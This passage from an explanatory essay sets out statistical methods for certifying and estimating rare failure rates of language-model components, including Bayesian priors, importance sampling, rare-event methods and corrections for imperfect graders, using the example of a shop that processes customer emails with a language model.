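A component with half the permitted failure rate fails the shortest test almost four times out of five. The shop should therefore guess the true rate before testing and pick a plan that a component with that rate would probably pass. It has to keep to that plan, because extending a test after a disappointing result gives a bad component another chance to pass. Shops that want to look at the data repeatedly can use methods designed for that.

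If the shop repairs the prompt after a failure, the count of clean tests starts again at zero, because the repaired prompt is a new component. The new sample can't include the email that revealed the fault, since the shop adjusted the prompt until it handled that email.

### The cost of many classes

Suppose the shop has 20 input classes and wants a 0.1% bound on each, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds are true. As in the earlier example with three bounds, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% equally and gives each class δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Each class then needs ln 0.0025 / ln 0.999, or about 6,000 clean tests, for a total of 120,000. If a person takes 30 seconds to grade each reply, grading them all takes 1,000 hours.

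The large number of tests comes mostly from testing every class separately. The correction only doubles it. Without the correction, 20 classes would still need about 60,000 tests for 95% confidence in each bound separately. Because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, going from 20 classes to 400 would raise the number per class only from 6,000 to 9,000.

Even a very good component would almost certainly fail this plan. If its true error rate is 0.01% in every class, a tenth of the claimed rate, the 120,000 tests produce about 12 failures on average, and the chance of no failures is about 6 in a million. Allowing up to three failures in each class raises the required sample to about 11,900 emails per class, and even then the component passes in all 20 classes only about half the time.

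The shop can save far more tests by allowing a higher error rate for the classes that don't need a strict limit. If two classes involve large refunds and need a 0.1% limit, but 1% is good enough for the other 18, the total number of tests needed, assuming no failures, falls from 120,000 to about 23,000.

### New inputs and repeated runs

Running the same email through a call a hundred times is much easier than finding a hundred new emails. How much each repeated run should count as a test depends on whether the component resembles sorter A, which fails at random, or sorter B, which always fails on the same emails.

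Suppose the shop tests m emails and runs each r times. Let σ_b² be the data variance (between emails) and σ_w² the prediction variance (between runs on the same email). The variance of the observed failure rate is

V = σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m r).

More repeats shrink only the second term. Let ρ be the between-email share of the total variance p(1 − p). Then

V = [ p(1 − p) / (m r) ] × [ 1 + (r − 1) ρ ].

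The first bracket is the variance the shop would get from m × r different emails. The second is the design effect, the factor by which repeating emails increases that variance. For sorter A, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1, so a repeated run is as informative as a run on a new email. For sorter B, ρ is 1 and the design effect is r, so repeats add no information. With ρ = 0.5, running 100 emails ten times each gives a design effect of 5.5, and the 1,000 runs carry as much information as 182 single runs on different emails. No number of repeats of those 100 emails would give more information than 200 such single runs.

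The same formula applies when test cases are similar in other ways. For example, results on fifty emails that customers wrote by filling in the same web form may be correlated, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors that account for such groups.

When the shop computes a bound after a clean test, it usually doesn't know ρ and has to allow for the worst case. An email is no more likely to pass all r runs than to pass one, so the probability that all m emails pass every run is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. This gives a bound of about 3/m that holds for any ρ and depends only on the number of emails. Three emails with 100 clean runs each would support a bound of 1% if they counted as 300 separate tests, but they support a bound of only 63% if the component might resemble sorter B.

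*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) used such repeats on prompts that test whether a model responds safely to risky requests. A first experiment with one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, sampled each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. The model failed in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0, so a low temperature didn't remove the failures. The 5.5% comes from one model on one set of safety prompts, so it is weak evidence of the error rate of a call that sorts emails.

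The second experiment tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of a public safety benchmark. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, the average failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every pair had failed independently in 14.4% of runs, only about 63% would have had no failures. The pairs that failed must have failed in about 2.4 of their three runs on average, which is much closer to sorter B than to sorter A.

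These two figures imply that ρ is between about 0.68 and 0.84. A small part of ρ comes from differences between the models, since one failed in about 32% of runs and the others in 7–11%. With ρ in that range, 100 runs of one prompt give as much information about the error rate as 1.2 to 1.5 runs on fresh prompts.

Broadwater then increased the number of runs to 100 per prompt at temperature 0, with 50 and 20 at two higher temperatures. He reports that estimated failure probabilities rose with the number of runs and settled only after 20 to 50, and concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates risk. That conclusion is too strong, because the average failure rate over many prompts has the same expected value with one run per prompt as with a hundred. Repetition instead raises the number of prompts that have failed at least once. Repeated runs therefore help identify which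 emails are unstable, but they are a poor way to tighten a bound on the whole class.

### Why testing can't establish life-critical reliability

Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight-control system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which means it would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one test copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

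They also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Developers test a program, repair each fault they find, and record how quickly the failure rate falls. They then extrapolate the trend to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the flight-control requirement. But the later faults cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in that experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

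Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in the same year. Ladkin and Littlewood later set out how much testing is required. To show with 95% confidence that a continuously running system fails less than once in 10⁸ hours, testers have to observe 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. For 99% confidence, they need 4.6 × 10⁸ hours.

A Bayesian calculation, which treats the failure rate itself as uncertain, reaches the same conclusion. If we start by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after n clean tests the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For m = n this is about one half, so a component that has handled 299 emails without a mistake has only about an even chance of handling the next 299 without one. A clean record supports a forecast about as long as the record itself, so forecasting a billion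 hours without failure requires either a billion hours of evidence or strong reasons from outside the test.

Neither argument rules out certificates for language-model calls, because these calls seldom need error rates near 10⁻⁹. About 3,000 simulated demands without a failure would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a system meets even the Sizewell B reactor's limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can quantify even extreme reliability if a system rarely receives inputs and can be tested much faster than it normally runs. In their calculation, testing takes only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because real-time systems are not usually like this.

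The shop could run thousands of emails through the model in an hour, but it receives only 200 a day, so the supply of real emails limits how much this exception helps. Suppose the shop wants to show that call 1 makes at most one mistake a year on average. At 73,000 emails a year, the rule of three requires about 219,000 tests without a mistake, which is three years of mail. An archive of old emails would help if customers wrote the same kinds of emails three years ago. Otherwise the shop would have to accept a weaker bound, generate emails artificially, or use a method such as importance sampling that concentrates the tests where failures are likely.

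Certifying a lower error rate also requires a closer match between the test inputs and those in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test records. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a rare combination of inputs. The developer's records don't contain that combination, so they show no failures, but a customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see the software fail each time it does.

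Their rule is stricter than the shop needs, as long as the shop accounts for how much of its mail changes. If a share s of the mail changes, the failure rate can rise by at most s, because at worst every changed email fails. A new type of email that makes up 0.1% of the mail could raise a 1% bound to 1.1%, which is probably acceptable to the shop. If the bound were 0.001%, the same change could raise the failure rate to about a hundred times the bound.

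They also require the program to be deterministic, which a language model is not, but this condition matters less here. The binomial calculation still works for a random component if each test uses a fresh email and no call affects another, because each test then fails with the same overall probability p.

### Adding prior evidence to the tests

The shop often has some evidence about the failure rate before testing starts. An earlier version of the prompt may have done well, or the same model may have handled similar emails for months. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and use the test results to update it. Unlike a confidence level, the result is a probability that the true rate lies below the bound, but it depends on the prior.

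The beta distribution is a common prior because it makes the arithmetic easy. A Beta(a, b) prior on the failure rate becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n tests, so a and b behave like failures and successes from an imaginary earlier test. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), the shop needs 298 clean emails for 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, only one fewer than before. If the shop instead believes that its earlier experience is worth 200 clean tests, it can use Beta(1, 201) and needs only 98 more. This saves exactly the 200 tests the shop assumed, so someone who doubts that the old prompt's record applies to the new one has no reason to accept the result.

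Few people can honestly state a complete probability distribution for a failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only has to commit to one or two statements, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". The method then gives the result under the least favourable of all the priors that agree with those statements. Ladkin and Littlewood cite an early version in which Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo combined test results with evidence that a program might contain no faults.

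The least favourable prior is easy to find for a clean test. Let w be the assessor's belief that the rate is at most ε, and let p₀ be the bound that the shop wants to claim. At worst, the rate is exactly ε with probability w, and otherwise just above p₀, where a bad component has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is at most p₀ is then at least

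w(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ w(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − p₀)ⁿ ].

An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the error rate is at most ε = 0.1% needs 83 clean emails to become 95% sure that it is at most p₀ = 1%. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 326, more than the 299 that the ordinary test requires. The method therefore reduces the number of tests only for an assessor who is confident enough beforehand.

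It also assumes that the 90% is justified. If w is badly chosen, caution about the rest of the prior cannot correct it. For ordinary code, a mathematical proof or a careful review can sometimes justify strong belief that the program has no faults. That belief is hard to justify for a language-model call, whose output can vary from run to run and whose inputs may be ambiguous. A small positive ε is more reasonable, and the best support for w would be a record of how often earlier prompts that looked equally good turned out to have low failure rates.

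### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a Bayesian model, HIP-LLM, that also draws evidence from neighbouring classes. It divides a language model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, which correspond to input classes here. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each subdomain, the assessor counts the successes in a set of independent tests. The unknown success probability is θ.
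2. All the θs in one domain share a beta prior with mean μ and strength ν. The mean is the typical success probability in the domain. The strength is a number of imaginary tests, and a high value means that the subdomains are probably alike.
3. The values of μ and ν are uncertain too, so each has its own prior. The assessor gives ranges for the parameters of those priors, and the model repeats the calculation for many combinations within the ranges.
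4. The model weights each subdomain by its share of the operational profile and adds up the results, first for each domain and then for the whole system.

Because the assessor supplies ranges, HIP-LLM returns a range too. For any reliability level, it gives the lowest and highest probability that the true reliability falls below that level. It can do the same for the chance of completing the next 10 or 100 tasks without a failure.

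Translating an opinion into such ranges takes care. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express an assessor's belief that reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9 by letting one parameter vary from 8 to 18 and another from 2 to 4. But the combination of 8 and 4 gives a mean of 0.67, which is much more pessimistic than the assessor's view. This makes the result more cautious than intended, which is safer than making it less cautious.

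The experiments provide little evidence about low error rates, because the four models answered only 42% to 91% of the benchmark questions correctly, depending on the subdomain. In a simulation where the true success probability was 0.586 and each subdomain had 100 to 1,000 tests, HIP-LLM's 90% interval ran from 0.545 to 0.610 when it had the correct operational profile. A plain model with flat priors, which treated every subdomain separately, gave 0.549 to 0.606. Sharing information between subdomains therefore did not produce a narrower interval here, although HIP-LLM's slightly wider interval is not a flaw, since the method is meant to include uncertainty about the prior.

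In the version with ten times as many tests, two of the three reported results can't be right. With the correct profile, for example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a median between 0.578 and 0.580, but the median must lie inside the 90% interval, which they give as 0.583 to 0.602.

### Borrowing evidence from other classes

Sharing evidence would help the shop most where it has few emails. Suppose it has tested its typed emails thoroughly but has only 50 scanned receipts, all of which call 2 read correctly. Those 50 clean tests alone support a 95% bound of 5.8%. If the shop estimates a typical failure rate of 0.1% from the other classes and gives this prior the weight of 1,000 tests, the bound for scans drops to 0.29%. With no scans tested, it would have been 0.30%, so nearly all the evidence for the bound on scans comes from typed emails.

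If call 2 really misreads 5% of scans, it still has an 8% chance of getting all 50 right. Even if it misread two of the 50, an observed error rate of 4%, the bound with this prior would rise only to 0.60%.

HIP-LLM is less rigid than this example because it learns the strength ν from the results. If one class had several failures and the others had none, it would infer that the classes differ and share less between them. But a shop certifying low error rates hopes to see almost no failures. When nearly every class has a clean record, the data provide very little information about how much the classes differ, and the answer depends largely on what the assessor assumed about ν. If the assessor's range for ν includes values close to zero, the cautious end of HIP-LLM's range will be close to what the 50 scans support by themselves, and most of the saving disappears.

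Sharing assumes that, before testing, the assessor has no reason to expect one class to fail more often than another. Statisticians call such classes exchangeable. This assumption may be reasonable for French and German emails, but not for typed emails and scans, because the shop made scans a separate class when it expected them to fail more often. A bound that relies on sharing is also closer to a marginal guarantee than to a class-conditional one, because it can be right for most classes and badly wrong for the unusual one.

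HIP-LLM lets its user decide which classes belong to the same domain, and it shares no information between domains. The shop could put the typed emails in one domain and the scans in another. It would then have to test the scans separately, and 299 scans processed without an error would support a 1% bound on the error rate for scans, without any assumption about the rest of the mail.

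## Can rare failures be measured with fewer tests?

Most emails in a random sample are easy, so most tests succeed, as the shop expected. If a component's failures cluster on a few kinds of input, as they did in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the shop can test those inputs more often than customers send them, then correct the result for the difference.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of email x under the operational profile, and let Q(x) be the probability with which the tester draws it instead. Importance sampling gives each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x) and averages over all n tests:

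p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If Q picks an email fifty times as often as it occurs in the mail, a failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average because Q cancels:

Σₓ Q(x) · P(failure | x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σₓ P(x) · P(failure | x) = p

Suppose 1% of the emails reaching call 2 mention two orders, and call 2 fails on 10% of those and on no others. The true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random emails, the shop expects one failure, and the standard error is about as large as the rate itself. If the shop instead draws half of its 1,000 tests from the two-order emails, each of those gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other email gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The shop now expects 50 failures, for an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. The standard error falls to about 14% of the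 rate. Random sampling would need about 53,000 tests for the same precision.

This requires fewer model runs and less grading, but the shop still needs just as many emails. To find 500 different two-order emails, it has to search about 50,000, or eight months of mail.

Suppose that gift-card emails make up 0.1% of the mail and call 2 also fails on half of them, so the true rate is 0.15%. Q draws these emails half as often as they occur, so 1,000 tests include an average of about 0.5 of them. In 78% of such samples, no gift-card email fails. The estimate then stays near 0.10%, and its standard error does not reflect the missing third of the failures. In most of the other samples, a single failure with weight 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.30%. The estimates average 0.15% across samples, but hardly any are close to that value.

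If Q left out gift-card emails entirely, even the average would be wrong, and more tests would not help. Q must therefore give a positive probability to every input that can both occur and fail. In practice, as the example shows, Q must also draw from each important failure region often enough to find it.

### Why a sharper estimate can give a weaker bound

Suppose the shop ran half of the 1,000 tests on two-order emails, and saw 50 failures there and none elsewhere. To get a 95% bound without assuming anything about where failures lie, it can bound each group's failure rate at 97.5% confidence, weight each bound by the group's share of the mail, and add the two. The failure rate on two-order emails is at most 13%, which contributes 0.13 percentage points. The other 500 tests had no failures, so the rate on the rest of the mail is at most 0.74%, which contributes 0.73 points. The total is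 0.86%, compared with a bound of 0.47% from a random sample of 1,000 emails with one failure.

So importance sampling made the estimate about seven times as precise but the certificate nearly twice as weak. The certificate weakened because moving 500 tests to two-order emails left 500 fewer to look for unknown failures in the rest of the mail.

A better choice of Q can't avoid this. For any Q, some set of emails makes up a share p of the mail but receives at most a share p of Q's draws, because drawing some emails more often means drawing others less often. If all the failures lay in that set, n tests from Q would miss them at least as often as n random tests would. A certificate that makes no assumption about where failures lie therefore still needs about 3/p tests for 95% confidence, as in the rule of three. To use fewer tests, the shop needs a reason from outside the test to believe that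 the emails Q draws less often are safe.

The methods below all produce estimates. They differ in what a user has to assume before relying on them.

### Learning where failures occur

The shop may not know in advance that two-order emails are the difficult ones. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns Q from the failures it finds. In their nine arithmetic templates, every permitted value of a slot is equally likely under P. The models answered by majority vote over 4 to 24 runs, and a tie counted as a failure. The method works as follows:

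1. Start with Q equal to P.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model on them, and keep the failures. If there are none, leave Q unchanged and draw again.
3. Give each failure its weight P/Q. For each slot, calculate the weighted share of failures that contain each value.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat from step 2 for ten rounds in all.
5. Mix P back into Q with a share of 10%, 30% or 50%, so that every problem keeps some chance of selection and no weight becomes very large.
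6. Estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

In the juggling template, the fraction of blue balls can take 31 values, so each starts with a probability of about 3%. One of them, 2/7, accounts for about 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures. Ignoring sampling noise, the first round would raise the probability of 2/7 to 11%, and ten rounds would raise it to about 55%. Q treats the slots as independent, so it concentrates less well on failures that need a particular combination of values. This makes the estimate less precise, but the weights still keep it correct on average.

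The table shows some of the estimated failure rates with 16 votes. The gain, in brackets, is the number of problems that random sampling needs divided by the number that importance sampling needs to get an equally narrow interval.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20b-low | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and remoras | 0.061% (16×) | 0.025% (3.8×) | 0.033% (5.3×) |
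| Dice | 7.2% (1.9×) | 2.6% (2.7×) | 0.34% (11×) |
| Popcorn | 4.5% (1.2×) | 0.37% (1.9×) | 2.6% (1.0×) |
| Fruit harvest | 0.31% (17×) | no failures found | 0.095% (156×) |

On the first template, all three models exceed 99.9% accuracy, yet the worst fails 2.4 times as often as the best. An ordinary benchmark with a few hundred questions would miss this difference. Gemini fails least often on the dice problem, but gpt-oss-20b-low does on the popcorn problem, so a ranking on one class of inputs doesn't necessarily hold for another.

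The 156-fold gain is exceptional. With 16 votes and 10% of P mixed in, the median gain over the 17 model-template pairs was about 4.4, and the second-highest was 17. With four votes, the same Gemini pair had a gain of only 1.06. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well for a single run, because voting concentrates the failures. The method is therefore likely to help less with a call that the shop makes only once per email.

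The reported gains are also optimistic because the researchers used the true rates to choose settings, which a user who doesn't know those rates can't do. For each pair, they tried many batch sizes, kept the settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, and reported the best remaining trade-off.

They knew the true rates because they could list every variant of a template, and each variant has a single correct answer that a program can check. They ran every variant 16 to 40 times, depending on the model, stored the outputs, and simulated new tests by drawing from them. This is a reasonable way to compare sampling methods, but it can't reveal a failure that isn't among the stored outputs. For models that never failed, they still report an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, which overstates the evidence because supporting that limit would take a million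 independent tests without a failure.

Kim and colleagues left 9 of the 27 model-template pairs out of the comparison because they had no failures. These are the most reliable pairs, where a method that needs fewer tests would be most valuable. Their method can't help with these pairs, because Q stays at P until a failure turns up. The lowest failure rate they estimated from observed failures was 0.017%, while "five nines" means a rate of 0.001%.

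Their estimate is correct on average whatever Q the method has learned, because step 5 guarantees that Q covers everything. Their intervals use the normal approximation, with a standard error calculated from the failures in the sample, so they are trustworthy only if Q has found every important failure region. They can check this against the stored outputs, but the shop could not check it on its own mail.

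### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a good Q in advance. It uses a score that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, and sets a series of rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which is the failure itself. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_{K−1}).

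A probability of one in a million can be written as a product of six probabilities of one in ten. If the tester could draw 1,000 independent samples to estimate each of the six, or 6,000 in total, the estimated product would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Random sampling needs more than 18 million tests for the same precision.

The difficulty is drawing samples whose scores already exceed a threshold. The usual procedure discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and changes each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score back below it. Text is hard to change in small steps, because replacing even one word can be a large change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore changes the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates the probabilities of the next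 text fragment. The score is the margin by which a chosen fragment beats all others.

The tests used three very small models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate the probability that a random sequence of fragments makes the model choose a particular next fragment, where the true probabilities were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, in which the rarest events occurred only about four times. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest events, so it estimated their probability as zero. An older method that also works on activations avoided zeros but systematically overestimated the probabilities. Splitting was closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors for individual fragments were larger.

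Splitting usually did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised over- and underestimates equally, but the older method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A company that would rather overstate its error rate than understate it has reason to prefer the heavier penalty on underestimates.

The product formula is a theorem, and the ideal version of the algorithm gives unbiased estimates for the distribution it samples from. But Parulekar and Liu sampled from a heavy-tailed curve fitted to the activations, not from the activations of real inputs. They trace some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The procedure may also reach activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

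### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

The failure can also be a rare reply to an ordinary email, as with sorter A. Importance sampling works here too. Q is then a second model that produces the failure more often, and P/Q is the first model's probability of a reply divided by the second's. The estimate is unbiased if the second model can produce every reply that the first can. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

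Physicists face a similar problem when they simulate rare events such as phase transitions. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used physicists' methods to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, continues one fixed opening with text that is very hard to read. They multiplied each continuation's probability by an exponential function of its readability score, which makes difficult texts more common. To sample from this tilted distribution, they repeatedly cut a continuation at some point, used the model to generate a new ending, and accepted or rejected the new version by a fixed rule. They then combined samples taken at different strengths of tilt and reweighted them to match the original distribution.

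Both this method and direct sampling used somewhat more than 400 million text fragments per measurement. Direct sampling produced few or no texts at the extremes, while the tilted samples reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower relative intervals. Many of the hardest texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model gave them surprisingly high probabilities. A tester designing Q by hand would probably not have thought of them.

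The reweighting is exact. A theorem also guarantees that the cut-and-rewrite procedure samples from the right distribution if it runs long enough, but nobody can prove that a particular run was long enough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some tail estimates changed by almost their full size, so those estimates may be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Their intervals account for random differences between runs but not for this bias. The method also needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether call 2 copied the right amount, can't guide the sampler until it has already found a failure.

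### Amplifying a fine-tuned model's failures

Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts a model to a task or makes unwanted behaviour rarer. If it works well, the remaining failures are too rare to measure by counting. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz use the model from before the fine-tuning to measure them. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write programs that compare secret codes with a function that always takes the same time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

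ALE places both models on a line, with the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the original at α = 0. Positive values of α continue in the direction away from the fine-tuning, and failures become more common along the way. A first scan measures how far the output probabilities have shifted at many values of α. It needs no grading, and it is used to choose a point α* where failures are frequent but haven't yet taken over. The researchers then grade about 1,000 outputs at that one point, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back:

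P̂(α) = P̂(α*) × exp( (α − α*) × s )

The slope s measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Graded outputs at one value of α are enough to find s, because, by a theorem, s equals the average, over all failing outputs, of the rate at which each output's log-probability changes with α. The two models' probabilities give that rate directly.

The theorem gives the slope only at α*, so the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way back to the fine-tuned model. In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5, and the fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. Over that distance, an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate threefold, and a steady curvature of 0.07 would have nearly the same effect.

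The assumption held fairly well in the tests. ALE estimated 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Reichherzer and colleagues also compared ALE with importance sampling on the same path. For short expressions, where failures take a single form, importance sampling was more accurate when the researchers chose its Q with a graded pilot test. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, against 1.36 for ALE, but it needed about four times as many graded outputs.

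For whole functions, failures took several forms, and the amplified model did not always produce the same ones as the fine-tuned model. In one case, the amplified model produced none of the failing programs found in the direct count, and both versions of importance sampling underestimated the rate by a factor of 60 or more, while ALE's estimate was only 31% too high. In another case, a single rare failure with a large weight made one importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high. Both errors also occur in the gift-card example. Elsewhere, one ALE estimate was about eight times too low and another was five times too high.

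A tester can't tell from the amplified sample alone whether a form of failure is missing. Reichherzer and colleagues could tell only because they had also counted failures directly, which takes many more tests. ALE's accuracy also depends on the point from which the graded outputs are drawn. When they moved that point one step further from the fine-tuned model, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. All this evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method needs both models' full output probabilities, so a team that fine-tunes its own open model could use it, but a customer of a hosted model usually could not.

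### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen so far

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked what a few hundred test prompts imply about the worst prompt among tens of thousands. For each test prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a count of zero failures, because two prompts that have both produced only harmless replies may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

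Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample becomes larger. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

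ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

For example, using two points instead of ten, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 above 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value. On a straight line, it falls to two thirds again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts, run once each, would probably have shown no failures.

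They tested the forecasts on two Claude models and the base models behind them, using prompts meant to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

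The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast considerably. Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the amount of computation needed to measure each prompt's probability of any harmful reply. They estimate these probabilities with less computation and use the estimates as input to the same kind of forecast.

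The theorem behind the method shows only that, under fairly general conditions, the tail approaches one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues give reasons for expecting the family that produces a straight line, but this remains an assumption. They also assume that the ten highest of 100 scores already lie in the tail, and that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. If the shop fitted a line to its September mail and introduced gift cards in November, the forecast would not reflect how call 2 handles mail about them.

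## What if the grader makes mistakes?

Grading 3,000 replies by hand at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, so teams usually have a second language model apply the failure criterion. This grader also makes mistakes, and if it errs more often than the component does, the share of replies it flags depends more on the grader than on the component.

### From flags to failures

Let p be the component's true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader flags, and f the share of correct replies that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate q is the sum of the failures it catches and the correct replies it wrongly flags:

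q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works as long as the grader is more likely to flag a failure than a correct reply.

Suppose call 1 fails on 0.1% of emails, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of the correct labels. In 100,000 emails, it flags 100 failures and 999 correct labels, so about ten flags in eleven are false. The correction removes them only if the shop knows f almost exactly, as three cases with s = 100% show:

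| True failure rate p | False-flag rate f | Flagged rate q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1.100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.099% |
| 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.098% |

The flagged rates are practically identical, so more model grading can't distinguish a perfect component from one that fails twice as often as the shop allows. To do that, the shop would need to measure f to within about 0.1 percentage points, which takes about 38,000 correct labels checked by hand at 95% confidence. Hand-grading 3,000 emails and finding no failures would certify the 0.1% limit directly.

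Having a person check only the flagged replies takes much less work. In 3,000 emails, about 33 replies would be flagged, and checking them would take a quarter of an hour. If the person makes no mistakes, the model and the person together have f = 0, and the only remaining problem is failures the model didn't flag.

Suppose the grading model catches 70% of failures (s = 0.7) and the false-alarm rate is zero (f = 0). The true failure rate is then p = q/s, where q is the rate of confirmed flags. If 3,000 emails produce no confirmed flag, q is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, so p is at most 0.1%/0.7, or about 0.14%. Lowering the bound on p to 0.1% would take about 4,300 emails with no confirmed flag.

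This calculation treats s as known, but the shop can measure s only on real failures, which are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a person would have to grade 20,000 emails to find about 20 failures. If the model flags 14 of those 20, s could be as low as 46%, and the 95% bound on p rises to 0.27% once it also allows for the uncertainty in s. The shop could create failures by changing a digit in correct extractions, but the model may catch these errors more easily than real ones.

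Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, with n model-graded replies, m₁ hand-labelled failures and m₀ hand-labelled correct replies, it is approximately

Var(p̂) = [ q(1 − q)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)².

Grading more replies with the model shrinks only the first term. With f = 1% and 1,000 replies hand-labelled as correct, the last term alone gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the failure rate the shop wants to certify.

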